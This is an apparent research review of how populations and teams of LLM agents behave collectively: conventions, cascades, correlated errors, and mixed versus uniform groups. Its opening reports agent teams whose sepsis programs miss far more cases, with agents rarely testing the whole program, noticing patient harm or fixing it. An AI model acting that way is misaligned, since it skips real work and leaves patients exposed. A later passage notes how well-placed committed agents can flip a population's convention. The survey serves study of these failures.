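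With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught a 59-percentage-point lower share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's capability therefore doesn't predict how much worse its teams will behave than a single agent.

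A program that misses more sepsis cases also costs less, so these gaps reflect a different trade-off by the teams rather than a difference in ability in the usual sense. But often nobody had examined that trade-off. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In a statistical analysis across models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 3.9 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that these behaviours explain most of the gap, but the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even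 though it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The remedies also allow a comparison of written records with conversation. On the sepsis task, a group chat improved the team's score by 12.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and a written safety specification from the manager improved it by 15.2. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, improved it by 26.4 points, or by 31.8 when combined with the specification. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

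Paliskara and colleagues found something similar in their shared-budget setting. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator, though the largest teams did not. A population that forms by itself has nobody to appoint a lead, but on the July message board, an agent with an unusually large budget took on part of that role without being asked.

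## Shared conventions and cascades in populations of models

Agents with no leader and no common task can end up behaving alike. They may settle on one name for a thing, or pass a post along until most of the population has shared it. Lu and colleagues simulated the spread of a norm in their study of Moltbook. Researchers understand such patterns better than they understand group problem-solving, and can sometimes predict them from measurements of a single agent.

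### A game about agreeing on a name

The best-known experiment is the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. A typical population had 24 agents. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

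Populations of all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now long out of date) nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about fifteen rounds for every model except Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent chooses each name after each possible history, so one can follow the process by hand. The table shows one plausible game with four agents and two names, Q and M, with the measured probability of each choice in brackets.

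| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q (49%), meets B, no match | M (95%), meets C, match | M (100%), meets B, match |
| B | M (51%), meets A, no match | Q (99.5%), meets D, no match | M (85%), meets A, match |
| C | M (51%), meets D, match | M (99%), meets A, match | M (99.9%), meets D, no match |
| D | M (51%), meets C, match | M (99%), meets B, no match | Q (84%), meets C, no match |

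After one round, an agent that matched its partner almost always repeats the name it played, and an agent that didn't match almost always switches to the name its partner played. By the third round, three of the four agents are playing M, although none of them has information about what the whole group is doing.

### A bias that appears in the third round

With empty memories, these agents choose M 50.8% of the time, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Yet populations settled on M more often than on Q, because a bias towards M appears once agents have memories of earlier rounds. Before its third choice, agent B had failed with M and then with Q, and an agent with that history picks M 85% of the time. An agent that failed with Q and then with M picks Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the two letters alike, these percentages would be equal. Averaged over the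 eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M in round three is 56%, and each agent that leans towards M makes M a safer choice for the next.

A population can be biased when its members show no bias, but only if one tests the members on their first choice, because a single agent with two rounds of history already has the bias.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to eleven pairs of words and tested Llama 3.1 along with three models that the first study had not. They found that interaction could reverse a preference. A lone Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, chance early in the game could determine which word won, but above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement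 chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

Some sociologists doubt that any of this is spontaneous. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed the game to fourteen models. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy, so the agents might be reproducing research from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models they tested interpreted the game as having a single opponent. A population also couldn't agree if its agents rigidly repeated their first success, because different pairs succeed with different names. The reply seems right about the bias, because textbooks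 on coordination games don't favour M over Q. Training may well explain why agents copy and repeat, but it may equally explain most of what a language model does.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds to its convention. They gave every agent a memory containing only one name, then added committed agents that always used the other. With enough committed agents, the whole population switched. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2.

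The extremes of 2% and 67% need qualification. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents, so 2% is one agent, and 67% of a group is a majority. The Llama 3 agents also remembered three interactions instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

The committed agents' positions in the network also matter. In the original game, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its contacts. On the most uneven network, the typical tipping point was 16% if the committed agents were placed at random, 35% if they had the fewest contacts and 3% if they had the most. An attacker who can choose the best-connected positions therefore needs about a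 sixth as many agents as one whose agents are placed at random.

### Agents left to socialise

These games give agents two or ten options and a score. Chirper.ai, a social network like X whose users are all AI agents, is much closer to Moltbook. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about seven million posts by 32,000 of its agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Posts by agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar as posts by agents in different communities. Part of this similarity was there from the start, since agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow an agent that already resembled them. An earlier study of a simulated chatbot society, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, found the same preference and suggested that models infer it from the characters they play.

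The similarity between linked agents then rose sixfold over a year. It also rose among agents that had started without a written personality. Hashemi and Macy read this as consistent with social influence, which Li and colleagues had looked for on Moltbook and not found. But Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal, and another of their results suggests a different explanation. The site's posts became easier for a commercial detector to recognise as AI-written over time, so the style of the whole site may have been shifting. Linked agents would then grow more alike without influencing one another. Comparing linked with unlinked pairs over the same months would help to separate the two explanations.

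The evidence on politics is mixed. The agents scored 0.78 on one measure of polarisation, against 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. But they had a much weaker preference than people for connecting with their own political side (0.13 against 0.58, where zero means no preference). The researchers excluded agents without a clear political leaning, which may have raised the polarisation score, and 84% of the remaining agents were liberal.

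Chirper.ai has only one history, so we can't tell which of its patterns would recur. To address this, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same small simulation ten times. Its fifty agents had fixed personalities and a memory but no goal, and they could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled on an average of about three lasting partners each. Of 37 measures of the networks and the agents' behaviour, 32 were stable from run to run.

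Some of the same pairs also formed again. To see whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the partnerships while keeping each agent's number of partners fixed. Pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled data, and pairs that lasted in at least five were 2.7 times as common. Similar personalities didn't explain which pairs lasted. Pairs whose first exchanges had a similar and unusually strong emotional tone lasted somewhat more often, but this didn't improve predictions based on how much the two had talked.

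However, the recurring pairs may be specific to one set-up. When the same personalities ran on Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs lasted in at least three of ten runs, fewer than the 21 or so expected by chance. Three other sets of personalities also showed no more recurring pairs than expected by chance, but each had only five runs, so the test could easily have missed an excess.

### Calculating a group from one agent

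It is hard to measure how a person responds to every possible social situation, but one can put the same question to a language model thousands of times. The simplest predictions need only one number from such measurements. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two meaningless options and a list of what everyone else currently chose, and asked them one at a time to choose again. Let *m* be the first option's lead, so that a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option followed

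*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 2, a 60% majority wins 69% of the new choices, so it grows. If β is 0.5, it wins only 55% and shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1, and complete agreement needs a stronger pull in a larger group.

In their data, the pull weakened as groups grew, and agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models may not have this weakness. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that for GPT-5 mini and two other models, the pull stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

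Most agents on a real platform see only their own contacts, which makes prediction harder. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied cascades, in which a post spreads as agents share it with their contacts, who may share it in turn. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on the small model Mistral 7B. A few agents started by sharing one of four political posts. Every other agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined could decide again whenever that number rose.

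The prediction starts from a single agent. Baumann and Starnini put each combination to the model 200 times to estimate *f*(*m*, *k*), the chance that an agent shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have (here *m* is a count). Because an agent can decide several times, its chance of having shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

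If an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.1 after the first, 0.2 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the probability that it shares at all is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

Network theory then turns this into a forecast for the population. Let *s* be the fraction of agents that start the cascade and *q* the chance that a link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. Then

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *A*(*q*)

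where *A*(*q*) is the average chance that a non-starter at the end of a link shares, if each of its other contacts does so with probability *q*. One begins with *q* = 0, works out the right-hand side, puts the answer back in and repeats until *q* stops changing. If it stops at a low value, the post fizzles out.

The forecasts closely matched the full simulations on all three types of network, including how many starters a post needed to reach half of the population. They were wrong when the researchers left out how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A forecast that used only the fraction, averaged over agents with few and many contacts, predicted that posts would spread through the most uneven network from almost no starters.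 In the full simulations, between 5.6% and 14.7% of the population had to be starters for this to happen.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the close match is less impressive than it looks. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so *f* describes them almost completely by design. Even so, measuring *f* took about two million queries per post. Agents on Moltbook read one another's words and have long histories, so forecasting their behavior would require far more measurements.

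A prediction can also fail because the experimenter measured the wrong thing. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), Fukushima studied groups of 32 agents deciding whether climate claims were true. From 31,824 queries to single agents running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Fukushima calculated that a wrong consensus should become impossible if each agent read fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. Fukushima registered this prediction before running any groups. In 1,414 group discussions, the prediction failed, and the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point.

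The weights that agents gave to messages were right, but the model also tended to accept whatever a claim asserted, more strongly for some wordings than others. Once Fukushima measured this tendency for each claim, the same calculation reproduced the results. With a second model, predictions made this way matched the results in 15 of 16 conditions.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People call conventions and cascades emergent, which can mean that no single member has the property, or that nobody could have predicted it from the members. A shared name is emergent in the first sense almost by definition, since one agent can't share a convention with itself. Flint Ashery and colleagues use the word in much this way, for coordination across a population that arises from purely local interactions.

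Whether the collective bias is emergent in the second sense depends on what has been measured. Flint Ashery and colleagues originally wrote that it "is not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". A year later, Flint and colleagues deduced it from isolated agents. They recorded a model's choice for every possible memory (there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories when an agent remembers five rounds of a two-word game) and calculated how often each memory changes into each of the others. For large populations, the winning word they calculated matched the one in their simulations.

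In a small population, chance decides which convention wins, so one can forecast the odds but not the result. Near a tipping point, a tiny error in the measured response can reverse the prediction of whether a post will spread. The network can also change the outcome. Passaro and colleagues found that large populations of GPT-4o agents settled on "she" rather than "he" when any agent could meet any other, but usually on "he" when each agent had four fixed contacts. A theory that ignored the network would have predicted the wrong word in the second case, although simulations using the single-agent measurements reproduced both results.

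Neither meaning settles whether a group has a capability. In the two-step problem with a shared record, one can calculate the population's 85% success rate from each agent's 5% chance, but that rate still far exceeds what the same agents achieve in isolation. A fad that nobody predicted, on the other hand, may not help the group do anything.

### When agreement is worth something

A convention or a cascade is a property of a group, but it counts as a capability only if it helps the group do some task better than its members could without contact. In the naming game, the task is to choose the same letter as a stranger. Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten and score 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points on average. With a convention they score 100, so an interacting population does better on this task than agents that choose at random.

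But agents can sometimes get the same benefit without interacting. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A because most agents chose A before their first interaction. A developer could also write the name into every agent's instructions. Forming a convention is therefore most useful when nobody could have arranged one beforehand. On OpenAI's July message board, for example, agents needed a way to keep others from changing their files and began to post HOLD.

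Whether interaction between agents is useful depends on the question. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that exchanged messages for eight rounds. On maths problems with two possible answers, groups moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. The agents gave their first answers before any contact, so the starting majority is what a vote among independent agents would have chosen, and the groups improved on that baseline. On political statements, discussion often moved groups to the political right, which can't be counted as an improvement because the statements had no correct answer.

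El and colleagues attribute the gain in maths to the greater influence of agents that hold the right answer. Fukushima reanalysed their data and found that, for all four models, messages from correct agents had no detectably greater influence than messages from mistaken ones. The agents' own leanings seem to have mattered more. If so, part of the gain might have come from answering the same question nine times. A control group that reconsidered its answers without reading any messages could test this.

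Reaching agreement can also make a group worse at something its members could already do. In some of Fukushima's discussions, 75% of the agents started on the correct side. A vote before the discussion would have been right every time, but after the agents talked, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

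## Do mixed groups of models do better?

In most of these experiments, all the agents in a group were copies of one model. The main exceptions are the Station, which combined three model families, and EinsteinArena, whose agents came from many owners. Mixing models may have contributed to their results, since models with different training may have different knowledge and make different mistakes.

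Two copies of the same model can still differ in their information, tools, roles (one plans and the other carries out the plan) or instructions, such as a personality to adopt. Copies with different information always have information to share with each other, whereas two different models that have read the same file may not.

Even when agents have different information, they have to exchange the right part of it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example with two types of connector. One agent knows which type a job requires, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance that the right one arrived. Exchanging these estimates leaves both agents at 50%, but if they told each other which type was required and which arrived, both would know whether the connector was right.

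### Copies that share their mistakes

Suppose a group answers questions by voting. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' scores. An *r* of 0 means that one agent's mistake gives no information about whether another agent is wrong too, while an *r* of 1 means that the agents always fail on the same questions. If two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

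If each of *n* agents is right with probability *p*, the share of agents that are right on a question has variance

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For independent agents, the bracket equals 1. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

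effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With 100 agents and *r* = 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2. With *r* = 0.2, it is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. The number can never exceed 1/*r*, so adding more agents hardly helps, and two million agents with a correlation of 0.5 would still count as about two.

Answers from copies of the same model are correlated even if the copies never communicate, because some questions are harder for the model than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that, as the number of copies grows, the accuracy of their vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. A vote among a thousand copies therefore gives the model's usual answer, even when that answer is wrong.

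The effective number applies when a group votes or averages its answers. With a verifier, one correct answer is enough, even if the other 99 agents fail. Even for votes, the formula doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because groups with the same pairwise correlation can differ in how often all their members fail together.

### How alike different models are

Mixing models helps a vote only if their errors are less correlated than those of copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different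 companies. The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to almost anyone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly measured the correlation between models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now out of date, estimated the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research cited in the paper puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

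The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because part of it comes from the unpredictability of the events. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, since both would be about 0.5 too low when an event happened and about 0.5 too high when it didn't.

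Errors were even more correlated in stock recommendations. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a Buy or Sell on the same stock, they all recommended Buy in more than 95% of cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. The majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, and Zhang estimates that it would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had been equally accurate but independent.

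But the comparison leaves out every case where one of the models made no call. DeepSeek gave 205 Sells in 746 calls. Because unanimous Buys are so common in the comparison, most of those Sells must have come when Claude or Gemini made no call. The 0.96 therefore mostly reflects shared optimism about technology stocks in the cases where all three made a call.

Not every study finds that leading models resemble one another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on how far their responses deviated from a standard across 62 tasks. The scores of a cluster of lower-ranked models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of the two top-ranked models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. How alike two models are seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure of similarity.

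When models share errors, a majority vote among them can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

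### What diversity guarantees

When agents estimate a number and their guesses are averaged, we can calculate exactly how much their disagreement helps. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses (their average squared distance from their own mean). Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their average guess is 105 and the spread around it is 225, so the group's squared error is 250 − 225 = 25.

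The identity guarantees that the average guess is at least as accurate as a typical member's, but the group may not beat its best member, and more diversity may not help. If a third agent guesses 180, the spread rises from 225 to 1,400, but the average individual error rises from 250 to 2,300, so the group's error rises from 25 to 900. A new member improves the group only if it adds more to the spread than to the average error.

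A stronger claim is Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best ones. For example, suppose a search is equally likely to start at any of three poor solutions, A, B and C. One solver can get from A or B to the best solution but gets stuck at C. A second solver can get there only from C. The first solver succeeds two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Two copies of the first solver still succeed only two-thirds of the time, but the two different solvers together always succeed, because each can take over where the other is stuck.

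The theorem assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and that for every solution short of the best, some type of solver can improve it. It also assumes that one type of solver has the highest average score, and that the pool of candidates is so large that the top scorers are all of that type. A group of top scorers therefore gets stuck wherever any one of them does. A large random group almost certainly contains every type, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution.

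The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this makes the theorem trivial, because its assumptions already contain the conclusion. She also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations succeeded because of randomness, not diversity. Page defended the theorem, and the philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that differences between the members' methods do explain the simulated results. In further simulations, Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that groups of the best solvers can beat random groups when the problem is less random. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's criticism and offers a rival theorem that ability trumps diversity, under assumptions it presents as fairer.

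Thompson seems right that the theorem is weak evidence about committees of people, since the best experts in a field are not clones. But a group of language models can consist of copies of the best solver. The assumption that the group never accepts a worse solution is harder to satisfy. Voting can't ensure this the way a verifier can. In the test on Colombian law, the vote did worse than the best model even though nearly every question could be answered by at least one model.

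### Whether the competent agents have the influence

Without a verifier, a mixed group has to decide which members to believe. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Akash Das and Ishan Roy tested how much a group's performance depends on whether its most influential agents are also its most competent. Their groups usually had four agents, running on small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions from many academic fields (MMLU-Pro), expert science questions (GPQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a simulated environment in which agents take a series of actions (ALFWorld).

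Each agent first answered alone. The agents then exchanged messages for three rounds, and each message included the sender's evidence and signals of its confidence, status and reputation. The researchers ran each main condition five times, reusing the same questions and, where possible, the same first answers. They had measured each agent's competence beforehand, and used a rank correlation to compare competence with influence. The correlation is 1 if ranking the agents by competence and by influence gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

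The table gives the change in the group's accuracy, in percentage points, from before the discussion to after it.

| Condition | Influence–competence correlation | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | TruthfulQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, equal status | 0.12 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Different ways of reasoning, equal status | 0.15 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
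| Both differences, equal status | 0.18 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Influence given to competent agents | 0.58 | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| Influence unrelated to competence | 0.04 | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Influence given to less competent agents | −0.51 | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Agents must weigh the evidence before following a source | not given | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

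In the last four conditions, agents also had different roles. In a separate test, roles added about 0.4 points, so they can't explain much of the pattern.

Averaged over the five tasks, discussion among different models of equal status improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. The gain rose to 2.9 points when competent agents had more influence, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points when less competent agents did. One agent held around 70% of the influence in both cases, so the concentration of influence does not explain the difference. Concentrating influence without regard to competence lowered accuracy by about one point on average, which suggests that equal status is safer when nobody knows who is competent. The three conditions with unequal influence ranked in the same order in groups of two to sixteen.

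A further experiment shows that status can mislead a group by making weak evidence more persuasive. Das and Roy showed agents the same evidence but attributed it to a source of either low or high status. Weak evidence for a wrong answer persuaded agents 16% of the time when it came from a low-status source and 42% when it came from a high-status one. Status had a smaller effect on strong evidence for the right answer, which persuaded them 80% of the time from a low-status source and 87% from a high-status one.

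The experiment only partly shows whether more competent agents gain influence without being assigned it, because the researchers assigned influence in the conditions with the largest effects. When agents had equal status, the more competent ones had only slightly more influence, with a correlation between 0.12 and 0.18.

The study also doesn't establish that mixed groups beat uniform ones. It lists a group of identical agents with zero change in accuracy on every task reported, but elsewhere uses the same label for agents that don't communicate. Every other figure compares a group with its own earlier accuracy. Das and Roy don't report how the best agent did alone. They had to know which agents were competent to be able to give those agents influence, so they could have skipped the discussion and used the most competent agent's answer.

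The results also warrant caution because the paper defines group accuracy by whether the group's final answer is right, but its two worked examples count the share of agents that are right. One of these examples gives 124 as the correct answer and then calls an agent's switch from 122 to 124 a mistake. Das and Roy haven't yet released their code, so others can't easily check which definition they used for the table.

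*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that when proprietary and open models shared a network and researchers didn't assign influence, the proprietary models generally gained more of it. That is a good sign if proprietary models are more capable, but an agent's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it is right on a particular question.

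*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) examined whether mixed teams use their experts. Each team had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on some tasks. The teams discussed 100 questions from each of five benchmarks over four rounds and then voted.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
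|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but this comparison uses the last column, which assumes the team always picks a member with the right answer. The teams were about level with the best single model on four benchmarks and clearly behind it on MATH-500. Discussion beat a simple vote on all five but used more computing. When the researchers told the teams which member was most expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks. Nobody would have that information in practice, but the result shows these mixed teams had knowledge they weren't using.

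In a separate task, teams of older models ranked items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One member, the expert, had the official reasoning. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's alone, and telling everyone who the expert was made little difference. The other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Larger teams did worse.

### Mixed and uniform groups on the same budget

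Mixing models can lower a group's accuracy by adding weaker members. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examined a method in which several models each write an answer and another model combines them. Taking all the answers from one strong model generally worked better than taking them from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) measured this effect in small open models. They formed teams from two models, with two copies of one and one of the other. Teams averaged 83.0% with two copies of the stronger model and 79.8% with two copies of the weaker one. The researchers also tested 80 teams of three different models. Teams of strong models scored 93.7% and teams of weak models 75.6%, although both kinds were equally mixed.

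The main experiment compared debate with voting, using nine answers for each. Three different models either debated for three rounds or each answered three times in isolation, with a vote over the nine answers. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Mixed teams did have an advantage over teams of copies in debate, correcting 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 42.9%. But voting on more independent answers worked at least as well, and the models didn't have to read one another's arguments.

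*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is much more favourable to mixing. It reports that, in experiments with models of seven or eight billion parameters, two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. However, its chart of the effect of mixing models compares the mixture with the average of the three models alone. A mixture can beat that average and still lose to copies of the best of the three.

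The two studies' results on giving agents different personalities are compatible, although here too they appear to disagree. In Yang, Qu and colleagues' data, sixteen agents with varied personas scored 92.1% on school arithmetic, against 89.7% with uniform ones. Ferreira and colleagues also found that varied personas did less harm than near-identical ones, but agents with no persona did better than either. Three near-identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on arithmetic and 7.3 on common-sense questions. Different instructions are therefore a poor substitute for different knowledge, at least in small models.

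Mixing looks more useful when the models do different jobs. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which one model planned a task and another carried it out, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. It compared each mixed pair with spending the same money on two uniform teams, each using one of the pair's models for both jobs, and dividing the tasks between them. If one uniform team costs $1 per task and solves 40%, and the other costs $3 and solves 60%, a mixed team that costs $2 has to solve more than 50% to do better than an even split of tasks between them.

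On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax beat this standard by 44 points, but the same two models with their roles reversed fell 8.1 points below it, and Claude planning for GLM fell 36 points below it. The best mixed pairs gained 27.8 points on tool use, 16.7 on mathematics and 12.4 on medical tasks. Mixing made almost no difference on financial questions, where the four models were about equally good. Each gain is the best of twelve possible pairings on that kind of task, so luck probably inflates these figures. Still, the gap between the two GPT-5.4 and MiniMax pairings suggests that the benefit comes from giving each model the right job.

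*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results, by arguing that diversity helps only if the group is good enough at selecting a final answer. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60%, and at least one of them is right on 95% of questions. Choosing among their answers at random gives 70%, and always choosing a right answer when there is one gives 95%. Copies of the best model that always agree score 80%. If a group chooses perfectly a fraction *s* of the time and at random otherwise, the mixture beats the copies when

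95*s* + 70(1 − *s*) > 80

which means that *s* has to exceed 0.4. Mixing should therefore pay most when a verifier makes selection easy, and least when the group has to rely on status or compromise.

### Where copies have the advantage

The similarity that makes copies poor voters can help them coordinate. If two people have to meet in a city without arranging a place, they will probably go to a landmark that each expects the other to choose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often match or beat people in such games, and do well when what stands out to them fits the task. *More than Independent* (2026) cites research in which pairs of copies agreed on an answer much more often than pairs of people. These comparisons with people don't show how well two different models would coordinate, but two copies should be better than two different models at guessing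 where the other has left a file or what it will do next.

Copies of a model may also understand one another with less explanation, as the terse messages on OpenAI's July board suggest. An agent built on another model might have misread those messages or needed longer ones. The large gains that Eichhorn and colleagues measured with Gemini 4 Argon also came from groups of copies.

This advantage matters less on a platform like EinsteinArena, where different models don't need to guess where to look or whom to believe. Mixing models probably has the best chance of helping on this kind of platform. Researchers could test this by giving the same open problems and budget to a mixed group and to a group of copies of the strongest model.

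## How much can be credited to interaction?

A group of agents can succeed for many reasons unrelated to contact between its members. The table compares the main cases on the features that might explain their results. For the hidden functions, it gives the figures for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that gained most from a message board.

| | Moltbook | EinsteinArena | OpenAI's July board | Hidden functions | AutoScientists |
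|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Li and colleagues | *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* | Wijk and colleagues | Eichhorn and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| Population | Probably thousands or tens of thousands of active agents | Agents from many owners, total unknown | About 1,200, mostly one model | Five copies of one model | Nine copies of one model |
| Shared goal | None | First place on the same problems | Passing the same test | Predicting the same eight functions | Improving the same program |
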